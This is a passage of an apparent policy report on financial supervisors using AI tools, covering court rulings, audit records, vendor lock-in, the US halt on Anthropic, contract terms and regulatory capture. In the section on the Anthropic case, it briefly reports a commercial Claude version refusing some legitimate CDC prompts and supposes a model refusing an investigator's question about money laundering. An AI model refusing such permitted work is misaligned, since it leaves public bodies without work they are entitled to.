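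Courts have begun to judge decisions that public bodies made with language models, though apparently none by a financial supervisor. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the government had unlawfully terminated more than 1,400 humanities grants. Officials had used ChatGPT to identify material related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* reports that the judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. She based the ruling on free speech, equal protection and a lack of legal authority, so it sets no standard for the reliability of AI, but it suggests that an agency can't shift the blame for an unlawful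 decision to its software.

### When the model is secret or no longer available

Courts have disagreed about how far a public body may rely on a secret model. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing even though the developer kept its method secret, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let Houston's teachers pursue a due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check the secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal.

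The EU's Court of Justice has gone further for individuals. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much to disclose. These rulings are based on data protection law, so they could help an individual trader but not a bank.

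A supervisor can mostly avoid the problem by using the tool only to find evidence. Before the supervisor issues a decision, a lawyer can remove every AI output from the file and check whether the remaining documents and testimony still prove the breach. If they do, the firm can contest the case without examining how the model works.

Some findings depend on a model's output. Suppose a language model classifies 3,000 of a broker's 10,000 recorded sales calls as misleading, and the vendor then withdraws the model. The saved classifications show what the investigators saw, but nobody can run the model again to test it. Instead of relying on the model, staff could listen to a random sample of 400 calls. If they judge 120 of them misleading, the true share is probably between about 26% and 35%, and the broker's lawyers can listen to the same calls. A supervisor that uses an open-weight model can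 also keep a copy of the exact version for as long as an appeal is possible.

### How the EU AI Act treats supervisors

Public authorities that use AI are "deployers" under the EU's AI Act, and their strictest duties apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes scoring consumers' credit but not supervising banks, so a bank's credit-scoring tool is high-risk, while a supervisor's tool for ranking banks for examination normally is not.

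The position is less clear for authorities that investigate crimes such as insider dealing. The list includes some law enforcement tools, for example those that assess the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The Act's recitals place certain administrative work by tax authorities, customs authorities and financial intelligence units outside the law enforcement category, but do not mention securities regulators. An authority with criminal powers should therefore get legal advice on each tool.

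For high-risk systems, the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it mentions automation bias. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, far less than an enforcement case and an appeal usually take. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. A supervisor can apply the oversight rules to its other tools too, but it should keep records for longer than six months.

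### A record of one case

Suppose the complaints tool described earlier flags a broker's sale of high-risk bonds to a retired couple. The reviewer receives the file in a queue that also contains unflagged files, and the tool's output stays hidden until she has recorded her initial assessment.

| Stage | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Date, version of the model and other software, full prompt, documents supplied, alert threshold, complete output of every run | Flagged in four of five runs as a possible unsuitable sale; no risk warning found |
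| First view | Reviewer's name and opinion before she sees the output | Sale looks unsuitable for the couple's age and income |
| Sources checked | Each document or recording she opened, and what she looked for but could not find | Application form, sales call, signed risk warning on page 31 |
| Comparison | Where she agrees or disagrees with the tool, any change of mind, and why | Agrees that the sale looks unsuitable; the tool missed the warning |
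| Firm's reply | Evidence in the broker's favour and how staff dealt with it | Broker says the couple had traded bonds before; account records show one small purchase |
| Decision | The accountable official, the rule, the reasons and the evidence for each | Breach of the suitability rule, based on the form, the call and the account records |

The system should fill in the first row automatically, because staff will not copy out a prompt for every flag. It should also lock each entry and store later corrections separately, so that nobody can rewrite the first view after learning the outcome. When staff close a case without action, they need only a short entry recording whether the system flagged it, which documents they checked and why they closed it.

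The authority can test a record by giving it to an experienced colleague who knows nothing about the case. If the colleague can't explain from the documents why the official decided as she did, the broker's lawyers will probably find the same gap.

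## Preparing for a vendor's failure, withdrawal or price rise

A supervisor can lose a tool that works well. The vendor may go bankrupt, retire the model, change its terms or raise its price, or a government may forbid the supervisor to use the tool. The harm depends partly on concentration, where many institutions depend on the same few providers, and on lock-in, where leaving a vendor would take so much time or money that the client stays with a worse deal.

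Concentration and lock-in don't always go together. An authority that uses the world's most popular model only to polish letters adds to concentration but could switch in an afternoon. One that has built its case system around a small local integrator may need a year to leave, even if nobody else depends on that company. An authority can reduce its own lock-in by preparing, but acting alone it can do little about concentration except avoid adding to it where a failure would do the most harm.

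### Providers that supervisors and firms share

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked regulators and financial firms whose foundation models (large general-purpose models) they use. Respondents could name several.

| Provider | Regulators | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% | 76% |
| Microsoft | 26% | 18% |
| Google | 22% | 57% |
| Meta | 17% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 35% |
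| DeepSeek | 9% | 15% |
| No foundation model | 24% | 5% |

OpenAI is the most widely used vendor among both firms and regulators, followed by Google and Anthropic among firms and by Microsoft and Google among regulators. Some of the use attributed to Microsoft may be use of OpenAI's models. The survey listed Microsoft's option as Phi, a family of small models, and some regulators who ticked it may have meant Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

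If regulators and firms chose their models independently, both would use OpenAI in about 36% of regulator-firm pairs (0.48 × 0.76). If a supervisor used OpenAI, about three in four of its firms would too. These figures are rough because the survey counts any use, so a bank that drafts advertisements with a model counts the same as one that screens payments with it. The answers also date from the winter of 2025 to 2026, and the Centre expects the shares to have changed since.

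Regulators and firms overlap less in their choice of cloud services. Firms most often use Amazon Web Services (46%), which only 10% of regulators use. Regulators that use a cloud mostly choose Microsoft's Azure (39%), which 29% of firms also use.

Sharing an AI vendor with the banks it oversees matters most to a supervisor in a crisis. If the vendor's service failed on the morning of a market crash, banks that use it to check payments or answer customers would fall back on slower methods and make more mistakes. Dozens of them would send the supervisor incident reports, and the tool that normally summarises those reports would be down too. A security breach at the vendor could have the same effect, because the banks and the supervisor might all have to disconnect at once. For now, most supervisors would manage because their staff can still do the work without the tool, but that will change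 if they come to rely on it.

Many supervisors would not know in advance that they rely on the same AI vendors as the firms they oversee. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only a small share of regulators collect data on their firms' dependence on outside AI companies, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

### Mapping hidden overlap

Tools from different sellers can depend on the same model or the same cloud. A supervisor can start looking for these overlaps in its inventory of AI tools, but it needs to know more than each seller's name. For each tool, it should ask the seller in writing which model the tool uses, which company runs that model, in which cloud, and which model the tool switches to if the first one fails.

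| Tool | Seller | Model | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint flags | Integrator A | Vendor X | Cloud 1 |
| Filing summaries | Vendor X | Vendor X | Cloud 2 |
| Prospectus checks | Vendor Y | Vendor Y | Cloud 1 |
| Staff chatbot | Software company B | Vendor X | Cloud 1 |
| Search of board minutes | Built in-house | Open-weight | Own machines |

Although the authority's five tools come from five sources, three would stop working if Vendor X withdrew its model. Three would also stop if Cloud 1 failed. Two tools, the complaint flags and the chatbot, are in both groups because they depend on both providers. The authority can ask its firms which models and cloud providers their own tools depend on, to see which firms would lose a tool at the same time.

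Official inventories often miss agencies' links to AI vendors. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 US agencies and found that about half mentioned Anthropic or its model Claude, a count it called almost certainly too low. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI, which accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 Treasury engineers used it to write code.

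### The US halt on Anthropic

Those links became an urgent concern in February 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not consider Claude safe for either purpose. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over its operations. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War,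 Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide the service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

On 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In the same post, he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using the products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

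In practice, many civilian agencies had hours or days to stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it that same day, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, removed it from their shared AI platform. On 2 March, Jones and Babu (2026) reported in *US Treasury, federal housing agency ending use of Anthropic products* that the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) were ending all use of the company's products. So were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the FHFA oversees, which meant that a supervisor and firms it supervises dropped the same supplier on the same day. This would be harder elsewhere, because most supervisors can't choose a bank's software, whereas the FHFA also runs the two companies as their conservator.

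The court record shows that financial authorities reacted differently.

| Authority | What it did | Result in the California court |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Announced the end of all use on 2 March; Claude was gone by the end of the week | Its order was unlawful |
| FHFA | Announced the end of all use on 2 March | Its order was unlawful, but the injunction does not reach its acts as conservator |
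| SEC | Told staff to "pull Claude off the website" | It lost on free speech and due process, but won on a separate claim because its step was not shown to be final |
| Federal Reserve Board | Anthropic conceded there was no evidence that it took part | Judgment for the Board |
| OCC and FDIC | Not defendants | No finding |

The lack of a finding on the OCC and the FDIC does not mean that they kept Claude or ever used it. The President addressed every agency, and the OCC is part of the Treasury.

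A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the department's engineers had moved easily from Claude to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The State Department had built its chatbot, StateChat, on several models, so it could drop one. PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label* reports that StateChat switched from Claude to OpenAI. NASA had one chatbot based on Claude and planned another, with no obvious substitute, but said it would meet the six-month deadline to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services turned Claude off and told its divisions to find out what depended on it.

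The Treasury's experience is only mildly reassuring for a supervisor. Engineers test code as they write it, so they soon notice if a new assistant is worse. But a tool that flags complaints can get worse without anyone noticing, so the supervisor would have to validate it again before relying on it. The armed forces used Claude more deeply and expected more trouble. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes an unnamed defence source who told reporters in February that disentangling Claude would be an enormous pain.

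Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, a federal judge in California ordered a return to the situation before the President's post, but did not require the Department of War to use Claude (Lin, 2026). According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then allowed government employees to continue using Claude.

On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems. It relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. The judge stressed that the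 department remained free to choose another vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, in a parallel case about a second label that Hegseth had issued under a 2018 procurement law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that can enforce limits the department finds unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, raises the same concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

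Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while the California judgment stops the other agencies it covers from carrying out the President's order. The Treasury, the FHFA and the SEC may therefore use Claude again, but no court has ordered them to. A higher court could change this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was weighing its options, and the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

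The main lesson for supervisors is that they can lose access to an AI tool far faster than any notice period in a normal contract would allow. A dispute about military use cut off the Treasury and the SEC from Claude, though neither had any part in it. Claude had not failed a test at either authority, and Anthropic had not ended its service.

The case also gives supervisors a reason to read a vendor's usage policy before they buy. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model could plausibly also refuse an investigator who asks how a money-laundering scheme works.

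### Access to Mythos outside the United States

A supervisor can lose access to a foreign vendor's model because of a decision by the vendor's home government. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, for defensive work. It briefed senior US officials before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave access to government partners. At that stage, Anthropic decided who could use it.

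In June the US government put export controls on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could get around their safety restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The government and Anthropic agreed on safeguards within weeks. Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

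It is unclear what access European supervisors had to either model before or during those weeks. A supervisor that had built a tool on Fable 5 might have had to go back to a model outside the controls and repeat the validation. It would have had no contract with the US government to rely on, and little prospect of a quick remedy in court. Losing the newest model for a few weeks would hardly matter for summarising filings. It could matter more for an authority that wanted to know whether Mythos could break into the banks it oversees, since tests with an older model can't show this.

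An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because new controls could stop an authority from downloading the next version but would not remove the copy already on its machines.

### How lock-in builds

Lock-in usually grows out of small, sensible decisions, starting with the choice of data formats. Tools often make documents searchable by turning them into numerical embeddings. One model's embeddings generally don't work with another model, so an authority that changes its search model has to process its whole archive again. An integrator's platform may also hold the rules for matching people to firms, which an export of the raw records would not include.

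Staff spend months adjusting the instructions in a tool's prompts until the model stops missing scanned pages or confusing two kinds of bond. Many of these adjustments correct the quirks of one model and may have no effect on another, or make its results worse. If nobody has recorded why each instruction is there, the team moving the tool to a new model has to find out by trial and error.

Staff habits are harder to see. Examiners learn which answers to distrust, which filters to use and how to phrase a question. When the tool changes, they lose some of this knowledge, so for a while they will be slower and may trust the wrong answers. Some may have forgotten how to do the task by hand.

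The audit history may be a supervisor's biggest obstacle to leaving a vendor. An authority needs the tool's old flags, prompts and outputs for as long as a firm can appeal. If it can read them only through the vendor's software, it has to keep paying for that software after it stops using the tool. The authority also can't rely on its record of the old tool's performance, because error rates measured on one model don't apply to the next.

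Security approval adds to the delay. Anthropic's clearance for top secret work took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most supervisors need much less vetting than that, but few can send case files to a new company as soon as they choose it.

### Forty workflows and 30 days' notice

An invented authority has 40 workflows that depend on one vendor, such as summarising a type of filing or flagging a type of complaint. Each needs 12 staff-days to rebuild and retest on another model. With a team of eight, the whole move takes

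40 × 12 ÷ 8 = 60 working days

or about 12 weeks. The vendor's contract gives 30 days' notice, which contains about 22 working days. In that time the team can provide 8 × 22 = 176 staff-days and finish 14 workflows. The other 26 stop, and the last of them does not return for almost eight weeks.

Hiring is a poor solution, and less effective than preparing in advance, because the authority would need 22 people to finish in time and most of them would be new to the tools.

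| Situation when notice arrives | Working days to move everything | Workflows ready when access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement vendor needs four weeks of approval first | 80 | 1 of 40 |
| Replacement vendor already approved | 60 | 14 of 40 |
| Also, good records and tests cut the work to 6 staff-days each | 30 | 29 of 40 |
| Also, ten workflows already run on a second model | 23 | 39 of 40 |
| Replacement approved, no other preparation, 90 days' notice | 60 | 40 of 40 |

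The figures are based on the team doing nothing else, which is optimistic because the same people normally keep the tools running. They also give every workflow equal weight. An authority should rank its workflows in advance by how much harm two months without each one would cause, and rebuild them in that order. It may find that 15 of the 40 are only a convenience and that staff can do another ten by hand for a while. That would leave 15 to rebuild urgently, and the shortest notice period in the table would be nearly long enough for this, even if the team's only preparation had been to approve a replacement.

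A notice period does not help against an order like the one of 27 February. To keep working after such an order, an authority needs to have its most important workflows already running on a second model, or be able to do them without a model.

### Contract terms that shorten the gap

A supervisor has the most bargaining power before it signs. These terms address the delays in the example.

- **Notice.** At least 90 days before the vendor withdraws a model version, ends the service or raises the price, with the old version available throughout.
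- **Export.** The right to take prompts, logs, matching rules, thresholds and past outputs in a format that other software can read, at any time and not only at the end.
- **Subcontractors.** The names of the model developer and the cloud host, and notice before the seller changes either.
- **Price.** A ceiling on yearly increases, including in any renewal period.
- **Suspension.** No immediate cut-off for a suspected breach of the usage policy unless there is a serious danger, and a named person to contact.
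- **Help with leaving.** A fixed daily rate for the vendor's engineers during the move.
- **Insolvency.** For an integrator's software, a copy of the source code with a third party, who releases it if the company fails.

A supervisor is unlikely to get all of these terms. A frontier vendor sells the same service to millions of clients and has little reason to rewrite its terms for a small authority, and it will almost certainly not deposit its model's parameters with a third party. Buying through a cloud host or jointly with other authorities may bring better terms. Integrators depend more on each client, so they should be easier to persuade. They are also more likely to go bankrupt than the largest vendors, so the insolvency clause is more useful with them.

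Under M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, US federal agencies must protect themselves against lock-in through terms on knowledge transfer, the portability of data and models, licensing and transparent pricing. These terms are sensible, but the halt on Anthropic exposed their limit. Portability terms oblige the vendor to release the client's data and models, but they don't give the client a tested replacement.

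In June 2026, a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the British public sector's reliance on Palantir and argued that other companies can supply the same kind of software. That is a good answer to concentration, since a public body choosing a supplier has alternatives, but a weaker answer to lock-in. A body that has spent years building its data links inside one platform has to rebuild them to switch, however many rivals there are.

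An authority can leave a 12-week trial, such as the FCA's with Palantir, fairly easily if investigators have not moved live cases into it. Leaving becomes harder with each dataset added after that, so the exit terms belong in the trial contract as well as in any larger one that follows.

### Practising the loss of a vendor

An exit plan that nobody has tried tends to contain wrong assumptions. A supervisor can test its plan in stages, starting with the cheapest.

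1. **Restore the records.** Someone who has no access to the vendor's software tries to open a case from two years ago and explain why the tool flagged the firm.
2. **Test the replacement.** Each quarter, validators run the sealed test files through the second model and compare its errors with those of the first. This also shows whether the prompts still work on it.
3. **Turn the tool off.** One team works for a day without warning and without the vendor. Someone records what stops, how long staff take to notice, and when they produce their first usable output.
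4. **Move one workflow completely.** Two engineers who did not build it transfer it to the other model and count the staff-days. If it takes 20 instead of 12, the authority knows that its plan is 40% too short.

A team can do the first two tests in a few hours. The third takes a day away from supervision, so an authority should avoid running it in the week when banks file their returns. It often reveals dependencies that aren't on any map, such as a spreadsheet that an examiner has connected to the vendor's model without telling anyone.

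### What the remedies cost

**A second vendor** adds fees, security reviews and validation work, and protects less than it appears to if the two vendors share a cloud. If two vendors are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each vendor's downtime instead comes from a cloud they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year. The second vendor still halves the downtime, but the authority may have paid for it expecting a much larger reduction.

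Vendors can also be linked through ownership. Anthropic named Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates in the disclosure statement for its suit against the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case docket. If an authority adds Claude as a backup for Google's Gemini, the suppliers of the two models are therefore not fully separate.

Using two vendors protects an authority well if one of them is banned for political reasons, goes bankrupt or changes its terms. The State Department, for example, was able to keep its chatbot because it already used several models. If an authority worries mainly about such events, it matters little whether both vendors run on the same cloud, but if it worries mainly about outages, a different cloud should be its first criterion for choosing the second vendor.

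**An open-weight fallback** on the authority's own machines depends on neither the cloud nor the vendor. It lags the best closed models by a few months, which is acceptable for a tool that only has to work until the main one returns. The bigger drawback is paying for idle hardware and for engineers who know how to run it. A smaller model may be enough if the authority limits the fallback to its most urgent tasks. It still has to pass the same tests, because a fallback that misses half the cases can do more harm than a gap that supervisors know about.

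Falling AI prices give supervisors less reason to fear that vendors will raise theirs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents, which is much faster than the average.

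A client may not benefit from falling market prices if switching vendors costs too much. Suppose the authority with 40 workflows pays £50,000 a year for its model, and a staff-day costs £500. Moving would take 480 staff-days and cost £240,000, or £80,000 a year spread over three years. If a rival offers the same quality for £5,000 a year, moving would bring the authority's yearly cost to £85,000. It therefore stays and pays ten times the market price, even though its vendor has not raised the price. If preparation halves the work of moving, the yearly cost of switching falls to £45,000, slightly less than the cost of staying.

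Epoch's estimate also concerns model prices, but a supervisor may spend most of its money on an integrator's licence, whose price need not move with them. Introductory offers don't show what later prices will be either. FedScoop reports that Anthropic was one of several companies that offered their services to US agencies for $1 a year. An authority should work out what it would pay at the normal rate before it builds anything that relies on such an offer.

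These remedies should be proportionate to the importance of the task. If losing a tool for a month would only be an inconvenience, the best plan is probably to go without it. A supervisor might reserve the second vendor for the few workflows whose loss would leave a risky firm unmonitored.

### What the EU and UK regimes cover

Financial law already treats some technology suppliers as a risk to the whole system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. These firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, include certain terms in those contracts, and have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions.

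DORA also lets the three European supervisory authorities, including ESMA, designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Palantir. The authorities review the list every year.

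The UK regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then set and enforce standards for the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. The regulators cannot apply their rules until the Treasury designates a supplier. The Treasury had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to act before the end of the year.

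Neither regime directly protects a supervisor's own tools. Both cover suppliers whose failure would harm financial firms or the stability of the financial system. A company that sells only to supervisors would not qualify, however badly its failure would damage oversight. Even a designated supplier has no duty under these regimes to restore a supervisor's service first or to help the supervisor move to a rival. The supervisor benefits only indirectly, when a cloud service it shares with banks becomes more reliable.

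Supervisors can still borrow from the regimes. An authority can use DORA's list of contract terms for critical functions as a checklist for its own purchases. DORA's registers are even more useful, since they identify firms' technology suppliers and, for critical functions, many of the subcontractors behind them. An EU supervisor could compare the registers with the map of its own tools to find out which banks would lose a service at the same time as it did.

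## Managing conflicts of interest and capture

A supervisor that would struggle to replace a vendor has a reason not to upset it. The vendor may also sell the same model to the banks that the supervisor oversees, or may itself be a firm that the supervisor oversees. A conflict of interest exists when a supervisor, or someone working for it, has a reason to favour one side in a decision, even if the decision turns out to be fair. Capture occurs when decisions repeatedly favour the interests of firms the supervisor should oversee. A supervisor can find most conflicts by reading its own contracts, but capture is harder to detect because someone has to work out what an independent supervisor would have decided.

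### How capture works

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of capture, treats regulation as something an industry buys. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms and costs each member of the public very little, so only the firms organise. They offer politicians votes, money and jobs, and in return may get subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against competitors. Stigler tested this theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farms used many of them and where they were less of a threat to railways.

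Authorities can also come to favour an industry without being offered anything, because the industry knows more than they do. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that regulators of a complex field have to get their expertise from its firms, which moves policy towards what those firms want. The law professor James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators may also adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know personally, while sincerely believing that they serve the public.

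Both chapters appear in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Its editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, think scholars diagnose capture too readily. They ask for evidence of what the public interest required, of a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and of deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should.

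| Route | What would support it with an AI vendor | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Material interest | An official drops awkward questions about the vendor and then takes a job there | The questions had been answered, and the vendor hires many people with the same skills |
| Information and expertise | The authority's risk assessment repeats the vendor's figures, and its own staff can't reproduce them | Independent testers get the same figures |
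| Shared outlook | Staff who use the tool every day rate its maker's risks lower than colleagues do, on identical files | Daily users know the model better and are right |
| Deliberate influence | Vendor documents describe using the supply contract to change a decision, and the decision then changes | The authority was already moving that way |

An authority could test for a shared outlook by drawing lots to decide which teams get a tool first, since the teams would otherwise be alike. Intent is much harder to establish. If staff go easy on a vendor only because changing tools would be a nuisance, that isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, although it harms the public just as much. Their standard is right for accusing a vendor, but a supervisor trying to prevent the harm can act on the conflict without proving the vendor's motives.

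### The roles one vendor can hold

| Vendor's role | What authorities decide | What the vendor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to the supervisor | Whether to renew the contract | A small amount of revenue and a prestigious client |
| Supplier to supervised banks | How thoroughly banks must test and limit the model | Sales across the whole sector |
| Critical third party | Whether to designate the vendor, and which standards to enforce | Money and staff time spent on inspections and information requests |
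| Issuer of securities | Whether its disclosures to investors are adequate | A timely share sale, or fines |
| Provider of consumer financial advice | Whether a chatbot's answers need a licence | Freedom from duties to users and from compensation claims |

The supervisor's own contract is probably the least valuable of these to a frontier vendor. The FCA paid £375,000 for its trial with Palantir, and a model used across a country's banks would bring in far more. A vendor might therefore sell to a supervisor at a loss because the contract helps it elsewhere, so supervisors should ask why a price is very low.

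The conflict is more serious when one authority makes more of these decisions. The FCA supervises how banks treat customers, helps oversee critical third parties and decides in practice where its licensing rules apply. The SEC regulates the large US developers as issuers, but other agencies supervise most of the developers' bank clients.

The FCA may soon have to decide whether the makers of general-purpose chatbots need its permission for some of their activities. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led a review of AI in retail finance for its board. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA consider examining, within three to six months, how people use tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to manage savings, pensions, mortgages and debts. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the boundary of regulation, or leave things as they are.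 About 26% of people in the review's consumer research trust such tools for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply. The review came out in July, so the recommended period ends in early January 2027.

Other recommendations would bring the FCA closer to the same companies. Mills wants it to adopt AI agents in authorisation, supervision and enforcement, and to work with model developers earlier in the development cycle. The FCA could then be buying from a company, learning from it and deciding whether to regulate it in the same year. Mills also recommends that the FCA build its own capability to evaluate models instead of relying solely on assessments by firms and providers. That would reduce its dependence on vendors' expertise, provided its staff can test models without vendors choosing the tests.

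**The Mythos briefings.** Anthropic's Mythos model put financial authorities in the position McCarty describes. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to brief finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses the model had found. The request came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries. Only about 40 organisations could use Mythos directly at the time, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon and Microsoft. A supervised bank therefore had access to a model that many supervisors could only hear about from Anthropic.

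The briefings look more like an authority doing its job than like capture. Bailey requested them, the information concerned flaws that criminals might exploit, and Anthropic had reportedly limited access partly because the White House asked it to. But authorities that can't run a model have to accept its developer's account of how dangerous it is, and the developer has an interest in that account, since alarm helps to sell a defensive product and reassurance helps to avoid restrictions. During the same period, the FSB was preparing guidance on AI in finance, and Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said on 1 May that US bank regulators were considering how to supervise the use of Mythos (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic’s Mythos AI, Bowman says*). Before writing rules that rely on the developer's findings, an authority in this position could ask a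 government testing institute to reproduce a sample of them.

### AI developers as listed companies

Most of the large US developers now sell shares to the public or plan to, which makes the SEC their securities regulator.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Listed for many years |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
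| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Filed confidentially for a listing; has considered waiting until 2027 |

Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement with the SEC on 26 October. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported. OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June (Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026)). Its executives later considered a delay because of its growing losses and the state of the stock market, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*

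The SEC uses language models, but the public record doesn't show which ones. Szczepanik wrote in September 2025 that staff had access to "a number of" them through outside vendors, but didn't name the vendors. Claude was evidently one of the models until the President's order. After the August court ruling, the SEC could have resumed using it before Anthropic filed its registration statement, but the agency does not appear to have announced whether it did. An investor therefore can't rule out that an SEC employee used a company's own model to summarise that company's prospectus.

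Conflict-of-interest law would not necessarily stop a supervisor from using a vendor's AI tool to review that vendor. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an SEC lawyer who owned Anthropic shares would have to stay out of a review of Anthropic, but the rule does not cover the software used in the review.

The SEC's involvement with AI developers could grow. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. Its funding was undecided. If the plan went ahead, the SEC would oversee the body that tests the models, regulate the developers' shares and perhaps use the same models in its own work.

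### Does dependence change decisions?

The worry about AI vendors rests on an argument with three steps.

1. The vendor gains from favourable treatment by the supervisor.
2. The supervisor depends on the vendor.
3. That dependence changes the supervisor's decisions.

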